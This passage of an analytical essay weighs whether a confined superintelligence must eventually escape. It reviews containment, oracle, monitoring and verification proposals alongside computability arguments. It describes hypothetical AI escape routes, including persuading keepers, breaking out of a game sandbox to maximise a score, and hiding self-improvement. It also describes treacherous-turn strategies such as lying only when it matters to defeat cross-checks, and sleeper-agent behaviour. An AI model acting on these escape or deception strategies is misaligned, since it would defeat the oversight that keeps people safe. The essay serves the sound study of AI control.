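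The same paper concludes from a list of AI failures that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". One of its examples is AlphaGo, the Go program that lost a game to a human champion in 2016 but won the other four and the match. Yampolskiy's answer is that a superintelligence would not give us a second chance. Ordinary cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but with a superintelligence even one could be fatal. This is a good reason to demand a much lower chance of failure, but it does not make failure any more likely.

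On the podcast, Yampolskiy compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and said it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs from the first try and for a hundred years or more. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a comparable law that rules out boxing a superintelligence. A box can also have bugs and still work, as long as the AI can't find and use one before the keepers fix it.

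Whether escape is certain in the long run depends on how the risk changes over time. A box with a constant yearly risk will eventually fail, and a lower constant risk only postpones the failure. Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, makes the same point with Russian roulette in his Cold War essay *Nuclear War*. A player who switches from a six-chambered revolver to one with 600 chambers can expect to live a hundred times as long, but will still die if he keeps playing.

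A risk that shrinks can give a different result. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the box fails in its first year, *p*₂ the chance that it fails in its second year if it survived the first, and so on. The chance that it is still holding after *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Because 1 − *p* is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ). If the sum grows without limit, the chance of holding falls to zero and escape is certain. If the sum approaches a finite total, and failure isn't certain in any single year, the box has some chance of holding for ever. The chance that it ever fails is at most that total. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that the box ever fails is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

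| Yearly chance of escape | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, halving each year | just under 2% | just under 2% | just under 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 3% | 5% | 100% |
| 1%, doubling each year | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the yearly chance is 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%, and so on. These chances fall towards zero so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so escape is eventually certain. But the cumulative chance of escape would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. In the last row, the cumulative chance passes 50% in the sixth year, and the box is certain to fail by the eighth.

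Which row is realistic depends on the AI and its keepers. Repairs could reduce the yearly chance of escape if the number of flaws is finite and each one stays fixed. If the keepers switch the AI off, or release it because they have established that it is safe, the chance of escape is zero from then on, so the sum stops growing. Hellman thought the way out of nuclear roulette was to reduce each of the small risks that add up to disaster, and ultimately to stop playing.

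The chance of escape would rise if the AI became more capable in the box, which is the most serious reason to doubt that the risk will fall. Chalmers suggested running the simulated world and the AI's mind as separate processes. An AI that studied its surroundings would find no trace of the program it ran on, and would find it harder to improve itself. He also expected the host computer's speed to limit how far an AI could improve within a simulation. More boxes would also raise the risk. If a hundred boxes each had an independent 1% chance of failing per year, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 63%.

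Some risks don't depend on how good the box is. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* mentions wars, terrorist attacks and robot rights activists as possible causes of an escape. If such events keep the chance of escape at one in 10,000 or higher every year, the yearly chances add up without limit, and a box that people run for ever will eventually fail. This is probably the best defence of Yampolskiy's thesis. But at one in 10,000 a year, the chance of failure would take nearly 7,000 years to reach 50%, and the same reasoning applies to a box that contains a human-level AI or a dangerous animal.

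### The first ten years

The claim that a superintelligence would eventually escape is compatible with any level of risk in the period that a laboratory cares about. The chance of escape could be zero for the first ten years, or the first thousand, and escape would still be certain in the long run if the later chances added up without limit. This is because whether a sum grows without limit depends only on its later terms.

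An argument that a box would fail early has to show that the chance of escape is high from the start, which it might be for a superintelligence. Chalmers thought that an AI far beyond human intelligence would easily work out what would make people release it. Turchin thought an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be too dangerous to use even once, though an IQ that high may not mean anything. If they are right, the AI could get out in its first conversation, and the argument doesn't need unlimited time. The case for escape then depends on how large the gap in ability is and how much the AI could do with it through a narrow channel, neither of which anyone has measured.

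If they are wrong and the AI needs many attempts, its keepers can limit how many it gets. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes a similar position on general AI with the ability and drive to break through most security measures. It argues that such a system cannot be confined indefinitely, but that with robust security people could still benefit from it "in a limited capacity". When Fridman asked whether defenders could anticipate an AI's attacks, Yampolskiy said, "We can definitely keep up for a while," but added that the gap in intelligence would eventually become too big.

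## The case that imperfect containment is still worth having

Some of the people who most expect boxes to fail still want laboratories to build them. Bostrom is the best known. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), an excerpt from a news article, quotes him as saying that people can't expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time", which is close to the no-useful-time claim. But he also thought that limiting an AI's capabilities could be useful early in developing such a machine.

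### A supplement to alignment

Bostrom's two remarks are compatible because the first is about an AI that is already superintelligent and the second is about the period before that. *Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the reading-group guide to his book, summarises his view that capability control is a short-term measure and that at some point people will want to choose what AIs are motivated to do.

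According to Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom also held that developers must have some method of control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent. After that, the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could stop it from getting its way. On this view, a box gives developers more time before that point.

One objection is that a box only postpones the problem. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but is not a solution. Somebody less careful could meanwhile build an AI without a box and overtake the boxed one. *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online*, a forum post, argues against Bostrom that the main reason to hurry in making a friendly AI is to finish before anyone makes an unfriendly one, and that even a perfect box would not stop other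 people from making one.

This is a good reason not to rely on boxes alone, but Bostrom did not propose doing so. The reading-group guide also suggests the objection may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an aligned one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation. AI control, a current school of safety research, aims to get useful work from AIs that may be misaligned.

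Other critics thought Bostrom had made containment sound too hard. Brian Clegg, a reviewer quoted in the reading-group guide, wanted more thought about ways to pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. That would work on an AI confined to one building if its operators noticed the danger in time and were willing to act. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) casts doubt on both conditions, because people may have trouble judging what an AI is doing and may be tempted to leave it running for its benefits.

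### Why an oracle might be safer

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the most detailed early study of a boxed AI, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Making a superintelligence safe in general had proved much harder than people expected, so they examined the narrower case of an oracle AI. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

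Armstrong explained why in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He first considered the objection that if an oracle will inevitably persuade or trick its way out, all the effort should go into preventing general AI instead. He thought it unlikely that anyone could convince the world to back off from AI research, and he gave three reasons for boxing the oracle anyway.

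Armstrong's first reason is that a physical box removes some ways of escaping even if it leaves others. An AI with access to a factory could get out in many ingenious ways, while one without a factory has to work through people. He preferred crude barriers because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs".

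The second reason is that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each would have to give it most of their own values. If they built oracles, they would all want an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong argued that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to make than a safe oracle. He based this on a rough measure of complexity, the length of the shortest description of what the AI should value, and warned readers not to take the estimate too literally.

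This argument supports an easier kind of alignment more than it supports containment. An AI that wanted to stay in its box and answer accurately would hardly need a box. Specifying those goals is also less simple than it looks, since an oracle could choose among several accurate answers the one that steers its questioner. Armstrong acknowledged that an oracle might push human development in a particular direction through its answers.

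Armstrong's third reason is that keepers can add other safeguards once the AI is in a box. For example, they could ask it only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a thousand of its answers exhaustively. They would have to choose the thousand at random after the oracle had answered, so that it could not tell which ones to get right. An oracle that was wrong 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing, but one that gave one harmful answer in a million would pass 99.9% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about how the oracle would answer questions that people cannot, which are the main reason to build a superintelligent oracle.

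Armstrong warned that nobody could consider a superintelligence safe merely because it was in a box. He suggested imagining the oracle as a committee of extremely clever and persuasive people who work together perfectly and at high speed. The oracle could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, so their altruism would not protect them. It could also give them designs for brilliant technology with flaws they could not detect.

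*Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a further objection. To answer correctly, an oracle must select a few correct beliefs from a huge number of incorrect ones, which is already a goal-directed process. If so, an AI that only answers questions may still have reasons to seek more computers or data, because these would improve its answers. Restricting its output limits its ability to act on this motive but does not remove it.

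Armstrong expected little from further research on boxes. He thought people probably already had a good idea of how to restrict an AI physically, and that the larger gains would come from working on its motives. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy disagreed, writing in 2017 that essentially nobody had worked on stopping an AI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet.

### Testing an AI whose motives are unknown

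The three wanted containers because they thought developers would have to test AIs before understanding them. *The AGI Containment Problem* illustrates the danger with an AI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. A clever AI would find the bugs that human players have already used to run their own code inside the game and set the score to about 2.1 billion, the largest number its memory can hold.

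It might then notice that the software outside the game passes on the score in a format that allows a larger number. To reach that number, it would have to break out of the game and run code on the host computer. After two escapes that greatly increased its score, it might discover the internet and find many other games of *Mario* with low scores. Nobody in this story gave the AI a harmful goal, and the developers thought they were running an ordinary test.

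Testing an AI for this ability could give it the chance to escape. An AI that knows it is being tested will also probably try to pass, whether or not it has the property the test is meant to detect. Babcock and his co-authors therefore wanted a container that would let researchers test an AI they did not fully understand and trust the results. They wanted it to hold even if the AI turned out much more intelligent than expected, since a design meant for narrower tasks might unexpectedly produce the first human-level system.

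They also worried that laboratories would not use the boxes that earlier writers had proposed. An AI that can answer only a few multiple-choice questions is hard to study and not very useful, and a laboratory that accepted such limits could fall behind its competitors. They asked whether cheaper containers could still reduce the risk, and argued that they could. Their classification is based on cost:

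- Light containment costs about as much effort as adopting a new software library.
- Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop.
- Heavy containment severely limits how well the AI works or how useful it is.

Light containment would probably not hold a superintelligence. But Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a group that does not yet have a human-level AI may only need to keep its system from escaping before anyone notices a breakthrough. They expected researchers who knew they were close to human-level AI to accept medium containment if it kept their costs within the same order of magnitude.

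A cheap, weak box can prevent more escapes overall than a strong one if enough laboratories use it. Suppose a strong box prevents 99% of escapes but only one laboratory in 20 installs it, while a weak box prevents 30% and four in five install it. If the laboratories are otherwise alike, the strong box prevents about 5% of all escapes and the weak one 24%. The weak box loses this advantage if the AI is so capable that the box prevents almost no escapes.

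Babcock and colleagues gave evidence for that worry in their 2017 guidelines. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They thought it was probably feasible to fix all the flaws a human could easily find, but saw no reason to believe any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human AI. They still expected cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk of escape substantially.

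### Do these papers fit the consensus sentence?

The 2017 guidelines fit only a weak reading of Yampolskiy's sentence about a consensus. They introduce the idea that controlling such an AI is impossible or infeasible with the words "Some have argued", which describes much less than a general consensus, and they name three people. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Vinge, were already in Yampolskiy's 2012 chapter. The third is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control".

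Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy then agreed with a milder statement, that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They described it as a tool for developing AIs with more robust safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. An AI with value learning learns what people value and pursues it. A corrigible AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their attempts. An AI with both properties would not need a box, but the three thought developers were very unlikely to get them right on the first try.

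All of this is consistent with the permanence claim but not with the no-useful-time claim, since a container that failed at once would be useless for testing. One passage in the guidelines is hard to reconcile even with the permanence claim. It credits Yampolskiy with ways of restricting an AI's communication that would stop even a superintelligence from tricking its operator into a dangerous act. If that were right, operators could block one of its main ways of escaping.

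His co-authors may have influenced the wording, but Yampolskiy put his name to it, and three years later he republished the statement that confinement is impossible to maintain.

### Running a powerful AI only a few times

Alexey Turchin also expects every box to fail, and he concluded that people should ration their use of the AI inside. In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), he counted the use of a general AI in "ticks", such as one question to an oracle or one movement of a self-driving car's steering wheel. Each tick has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody can reduce that chance to zero, but people can keep the cumulative risk low by limiting the number of ticks.

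He used the self-driving car to show how much easier this makes the problem. An ideal car would make no more than one fatal error in a million hours on the road. If it makes one decision a second, that allows at most one fatal error in 3.6 billion decisions. An oracle that people consult about ageing or interstellar travel might have to answer far fewer than a billion questions in total, so it could have a much higher error rate and still probably never cause a disaster.

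Turchin wanted people to avoid general AI wherever a narrower system would do. He also suggested using a general AI once, to create a narrower program that would replace it. For example, people could ask an oracle to write a program that searches for life-extending drugs, then use the program and leave the oracle switched off.

This saves ticks, but it makes the one remaining tick more dangerous. A program that can search for drugs is far longer than a "yes" or "no", so the oracle has more room to hide something harmful in it, and the oracle's keepers have to run the program. Rationing uses of the oracle therefore conflicts with restricting its answers.

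A count of ticks also treats each use as an independent risk, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. But an AI that meant to escape could behave perfectly until a question gave it the best opportunity, so the risk would depend more on which questions people asked than on how many. Limiting the number of uses would still help, because the opportunity might never arise.

### The nuclear reactor and the safe operating level

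Turchin modeled a good box on nuclear power plants, which are designed to keep a chain reaction from growing into a nuclear explosion, not to contain one. He argued that people should likewise use boxes to prevent an AI from becoming superintelligent, and should not expect a box to hold one that already is.

In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Let *k* be the average number of atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If *k* is 1, the reaction is steady, and if it is larger, the reaction grows. If *k* were 1.001 and each generation took a ten-thousandth of a second, the power would multiply more than 20,000-fold in one second, far too fast for anyone to control.

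Reactors avoid this because a little under 1% of the neutrons come out late, some nearly a minute after the atom splits. Engineers run the reactor so that the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going. When *k* is 1.001, the power grows by only a per cent or two each second, which leaves time to push in the control rods.

Turchin, crediting Yudkowsky, compares an AI whose improvements make it better at improving itself to a growing chain reaction. He compares delayed neutrons' role in a reactor to that of a very slow oracle, something like a library, which helps people solve problems but can't quickly outsmart them. He suggests that there is a safe operating level, at which an AI is useful but can't break its box from the inside.

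He put this level at about ten humans working together, and estimated that an AI equivalent to more than 1,000 humans would break most of the defences he had listed. He described the first figure as an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and the gap between them is wide.

A single number may also be the wrong way to describe the threshold. Ten expert hackers are harder to confine than ten accountants. Turchin recognised that the danger depends on specific skills, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving ability, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The AI model that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox might exceed the threshold for a badly built box but not for a good one.

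Bostrom saw a related difficulty with stunting. It is hard to make an AI too weak to improve itself out of its keepers' control but still strong enough to be worth having. The threshold argument works only if some level of capability meets both conditions. Such a level plainly exists for current systems, since people get useful work from AIs that can't defeat every safeguard. It is much less clear whether one exists for the problems people want a superintelligence to solve.

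Even if a safe level exists, the people containing an AI have to know when it is approaching that level. The reactor is a poor guide here, because engineers can measure neutrons, while an AI might hide its progress. Turchin thought that an AI below superintelligence would find it hard to hide. To make major improvements to itself, it might have to build a model of itself, which would more than double the computing power it uses. It also could not conceal its thoughts before deciding to conceal them, so an observer who could read them might catch the decision. He conceded that the opportunity might last only a millisecond, and that most neural networks were too opaque for anyone to read.

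*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes a deliberately weak sandbox inside an outer one. The keepers expect the AI to break out of the inner sandbox if it comes close to having dangerous capabilities. A breakout would therefore warn them while the AI is still inside the outer sandbox. This design needs the inner sandbox to be imperfect, so the observation that boxes fail is not an objection to it.

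The trap works only if the AI takes the opportunity. Armstrong thought such traps were important during an AI's early development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise them. He compared them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which tests Adam and Eve only if they are less clever than God. An intact inner sandbox therefore shows either that the AI could not break it or that it chose not to.

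Turchin also drew on the reactor to argue for many layers. He listed about 30 confinement measures and supposed that each had a 90% chance of failing. If they failed independently, the chance of all of them failing would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so many weak safeguards could together provide fairly good protection.

This result is sensitive to both assumptions. If each measure had a 99% chance of failing, the chance that all 30 would fail would be 74%. The failures also might not be independent, because an AI that can defeat one measure is more likely to be able to defeat the next. Turchin mentions a similar objection from Yudkowsky, that a powerful enough agent may get through every stage. The calculation is most plausible for an AI around human level, where Turchin thought boxing could work.

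Chernobyl, his main example of a reactor accident, supports his case for layers but also shows how people can disable them. The plant had no concrete containment building, and its operators had turned off the emergency generators. They were simulating an accident when the real one happened. A laboratory that tests an AI by tempting it to misbehave runs a similar risk.

Turchin listed other drawbacks. A complete system might take thousands of people years to build, cost billions of dollars and be obsolete by the time they finished it. It could also make its owners overconfident and encourage more dangerous experiments. He believed helmets make motorcyclists overconfident in the same way. The system would work only for an AI that runs as a single program on one computer. He thought that if millions of AIs ran for many years, any containment system would eventually break.

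### Proposals that assume a working box

Some recent authors treat a working box as a starting point. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposed confining several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check one another. The AIs could not talk to people or directly to each other, but each could submit a proof that it was aligned and judge the others' proofs. An AI with a good record could leave its box once enough other AIs with good records had accepted its proof.

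The reasoning resembles an old story about students who miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. Their professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Liars who cannot confer will probably give different answers. Armstrong had suggested something similar for oracles, since a lie would succeed only if all of them happened to tell the same one. In both proposals, the box prevents the AIs from coordinating, so that their agreement is evidence of honesty.

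Negozio offers a mathematical proof that the honest AIs would stand out. If two honest AIs make independent errors with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, they give the same verdict with probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂.

Two honest members, each with an error rate of 10%, would agree 82% of the time. The proof assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only by chance, half the time. After enough verdicts, the difference would be obvious.

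That assumption excludes the most worrying kind of liar, an AI that tells the truth until a lie matters. An AI that behaved like an honest one but reversed one verdict in a hundred would agree with an honest partner about 81% of the time. The test could hardly distinguish it from the honest AIs, and its rare lies might be the ones that let a dangerous AI out.

More important for the question of boxing, Negozio assumes that people will first solve the problem of how to box a superintelligence, and he provides no plan for doing so. He also admits that keeping many boxed superintelligences carries a higher risk that at least one will escape than trying to align a single system does. His paper is therefore not evidence that boxes work, but it does show that at least one recent author regards whether a superintelligence can be boxed as an open engineering question. He even cites *Leakproofing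 the singularity*, which Yampolskiy gives as his source for the consensus, as an argument for studying advanced AIs in isolation.

*Containment Verification* (2026) tries to supply part of what such a proposal needs, a guarantee that holds whether or not the AI is aligned. Part of the motivation is that "sleeper agents", models that behave well in training and badly in use, can survive standard safety training. The approach is to prove something about the software between the AI and the outside world. The proof leaves the AI's own program unspecified, so it can make no assumptions about what the AI will request. Any result must therefore hold for every possible request, including those of a superintelligence.

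A proof like this counters the argument that an AI will always find holes its keepers can't imagine, but only for requests that pass through the software. Turchin pointed out that people would also have to show that the proof was correct. In the laboratory with the locked room, a proof could rule out any request to open a network connection, but it would not cover the cooling fan or a permitted answer that persuaded the employee to plug in a cable.

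## Does computability theory prove that containment is impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish the title's claim, because it is about a checker that predicts harm, and a box can work without predicting anything.

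### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the answer, and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from one with no instruction to stop.

It is often hard to tell whether a program will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open in November 2026, holds that no such number exists. If the program stops when it finds one, knowing whether it will ever stop means knowing whether the conjecture is true.

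The halting problem is to find a single method that can always determine, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day or never. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain this asymmetry by noting that a program that stops leaves a finite record that anyone can check, while no comparable kind of record covers every program that runs for ever.

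Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can find such a method. A modern version of his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program Halt(P, I), which always correctly reports whether program P stops on input I.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P as its input. Contrary first runs Halt(P, P) to find out whether P stops when given its own text. If the result is "yes", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the result is "no", it stops.
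3. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halt reports that Contrary will stop, it loops for ever. If Halt reports that it will loop for ever, it stops.

Halt is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so a program that is always right cannot exist. This rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still work out whether a particular program halts, as with the two simple examples above.

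### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divided containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) uses that result to block R or let it run. For a superintelligence, R is the AI's program and D is the state of the world.

To show that nobody can write Harm, they constructed a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It first runs a machine T on input I. If that run ever finishes, it carries out an instruction called HarmHumans(), which harms people in a finite time. The run of T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it is only a calculation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not:

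Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with a working version of Harm could solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no version of Harm can always be right. Computer scientists call such yes-or-no problems undecidable.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* extends the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, that it may meet any input such a program could have, and that its programming language contains at least one harmful instruction. The paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable, so no single algorithm solves every instance of it. In the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan said that this makes the containment algorithm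 "unusable".

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in their 2016 preprint that "such containment" is impossible in principle, but in the 2021 journal article they narrowed this to "total containment". They added that programmers cope with other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they wrote, the people containing a machine would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether it is harmful, which is a much weaker claim than that a superintelligence will escape.

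### Predicting harm and blocking it

The locked room in the laboratory does not need to compute Harm, because it is meant to hold whatever the AI tries to do. HaltHarm is dangerous only if HarmHumans() works, and a physical box is meant to prevent that. In a perfectly sealed box, the correct value of Harm would be "false" for every program. The theorem does not address whether anyone can build such a box, which is a question for physics and engineering.

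Alfonseca and colleagues define containment differently. They call a superintelligence containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Keepers who never let the AI act would fail the second half, even if they kept everybody safe. The argument in the journal article begins with experts testing an AI in a perfect container to decide whether to let it out. The theorem shows that these experts have no infallible general test, but it doesn't show that the container will fail while they look for one. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's 2012 advice that nobody should let an AI out of the box "regardless of circumstances", and keepers who followed it would not need the test.

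A useful box has to let something out, so the same difficulty applies to whatever the AI outputs at the terminal. Suppose the AI writes a program for the employee to run on her office computer. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do harm.

She could run it in a second box, with a monitor that blocks forbidden actions when the program attempts them. Pérez-Acle lists such monitors among the safeguards that his impossibility results don't rule out, because monitors don't have to predict what a program will do. But they need a precise description of what to block, which is hard to write for something like persuasion.

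### One AI or every program

In February 2021, a month after the journal published the proof, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The paper points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

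This reply needs refining, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program and the proof varies only its input. Containing a single AI could therefore involve an undecidable problem if the AI behaved like HaltHarm, running any program it came across and harming people whenever one finished.

Alfonseca and colleagues make an assumption to cover this, but it is too weak. An AI that can run any program need not run them all, or hurt anyone after running one. Alfonseca and colleagues also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could work through any program by hand, and his employer could still be confident that he would not attack someone after finishing. CSER adds that an AI's builders could design it not to run arbitrary programs.

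CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk. But that risk comes from the systems' complexity and would exist even if the halting problem had a solution.

### A keeper who may refuse

Harm must classify both safe and dangerous programs correctly. A cautious keeper can instead reject every program she can't prove safe. In the extreme case, she rejects everything, so no harmful program gets through. The "positive error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues describe could therefore consist entirely of safe programs that she rejected.

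Pérez-Acle works out what such a keeper can achieve. If the rule is "never open the safe", anyone who watches for long enough will catch every program that breaks it, but no checkable set of criteria can certify every program that obeys it. The keeper can still use a checkable list that includes the programs it must admit and excludes all the forbidden ones. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system works similarly, admitting an add-on program only if it can prove the program safe.

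Some safe programs will always be missing from the list, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate from the gatekeeper declaring it safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable gatekeeper can never issue that certificate, so the program never acts, which makes it safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) reached the related result that any fixed, reliable verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify systems that do comply. Hasan suggests supplying a proof with each system.

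A smarter checker does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider an AI that guesses where a program's flaws are, paired with software that tests each guess. A better guesser finds more flaws in the time available. But if the underlying problem is undecidable, the pair will still wrongly give up on infinitely many flawed programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a similar limit for an AI that never makes a false claim and whose users assume it never does. These users can easily prove that certain programs will always stop, but the AI can never reach that conclusion about them.

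How often this matters depends on whether the programs are written to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, and only 1.6% of them broke the rule. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30% of the violations, but running each for 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs that did the opposite of what particular checkers predicted. At every time limit he tried, every checker that took less time than a full run failed on the program written against it.

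A superintelligence trying to escape would presumably write the second kind of program, so the results for random programs offer little reassurance. But a keeper who demands proof can counter such tricks by refusing the program, though she will also refuse some useful ones.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory and time, and no real computer has either. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, and it will repeat the same loop for ever. In principle, someone could therefore find out whether it will do harm by watching it for long enough.

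In practice this is infeasible for all but the smallest machines. A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than a short sentence of text takes up, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut always works. A checker that is right about every program using *m* bits must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case, and must itself use roughly *m* bits or more. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that people would therefore need a much bigger computer to check the first one, and a bigger one still to check the second.

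A time limit makes the problem easier to state but not much faster to solve. If a program may run for only an hour, the keepers can find out whether it breaks a rule by running it for an hour in a sandbox. In the worst case, no infallible inspection of the code beforehand can be much quicker, which favours confining the program in a box and watching it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the finiteness of AI systems helps less than it seems to. People can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems. No algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself, either. This is a strong objection to inspecting an AI once and then releasing it. It is weaker against a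 box whose security does not depend on the AI's program, because the AI can rewrite itself without changing the box. Gumbau Mezquita treats boxing as one of several measures that gain safety by giving something up, such as the system's generality or the exactness of the guarantee.

### What Rice's theorem adds

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result: if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. A better definition of harm will therefore not get round the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, whose central argument, as CSER points out, applies Rice's theorem.

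Alfonseca and colleagues also applied the theorem to intelligence. No general test can identify every superintelligent program, so people might not know when the first one has arrived. As with harm, the result does not rule out recognising a particular superintelligent program.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. In a suitably simple language, a keeper could check that a program contains no instruction for opening a network connection. This check would always finish, though it would reject some harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

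Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI, and conclude that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe. In one of their designs, a "judge" examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The design assumes that the AI always finishes computing its answer and that somebody can write the judge, which may be harder to achieve. They warn that running a model repeatedly in a loop, as agents do, can destroy the guarantee unless something forces the loop to end.

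Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that formal verification could ever be useful for a superintelligence, because it works only for highly restricted programs. They compared the task with finding "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody had been able to establish whether about 40 machines with only five states would stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines are far harder to analyse, but people did eventually determine whether these particular machines would stop.

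### Yampolskiy's reply to Russell

Yampolskiy concedes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. He also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argued that people can design the machine themselves, with safety in mind, and do not have to control whatever machine they are given. Russell wrote that a machine they were simply given "might as well have arrived from outer space", and that their chances of controlling it would be "roughly zero".

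In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy agreed with this in theory but thought it unlikely to happen. He noted that a leading machine learning conference may attract 10,000 people, of whom perhaps 100 attend its safety workshop. He took this to mean that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first general AI. He then generously supposed that they are ten times as productive as their colleagues. Their share of the total output becomes

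(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) = 1,000 / 10,900,

or about 9%. He concluded that there is a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The same calculation gives 34% if 5% of researchers are safety-minded and 71% if 20% are. Attendance at one workshop is a poor measure of this share, since people who care about safety may have gone to other sessions or stayed at home.

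The calculation also gives each researcher a separate chance of building the first general AI. A large organisation is more likely to build it, and the outcome would depend on how that organisation designs and tests its systems. The number of safety specialists a company employs doesn't determine whether it follows their advice.

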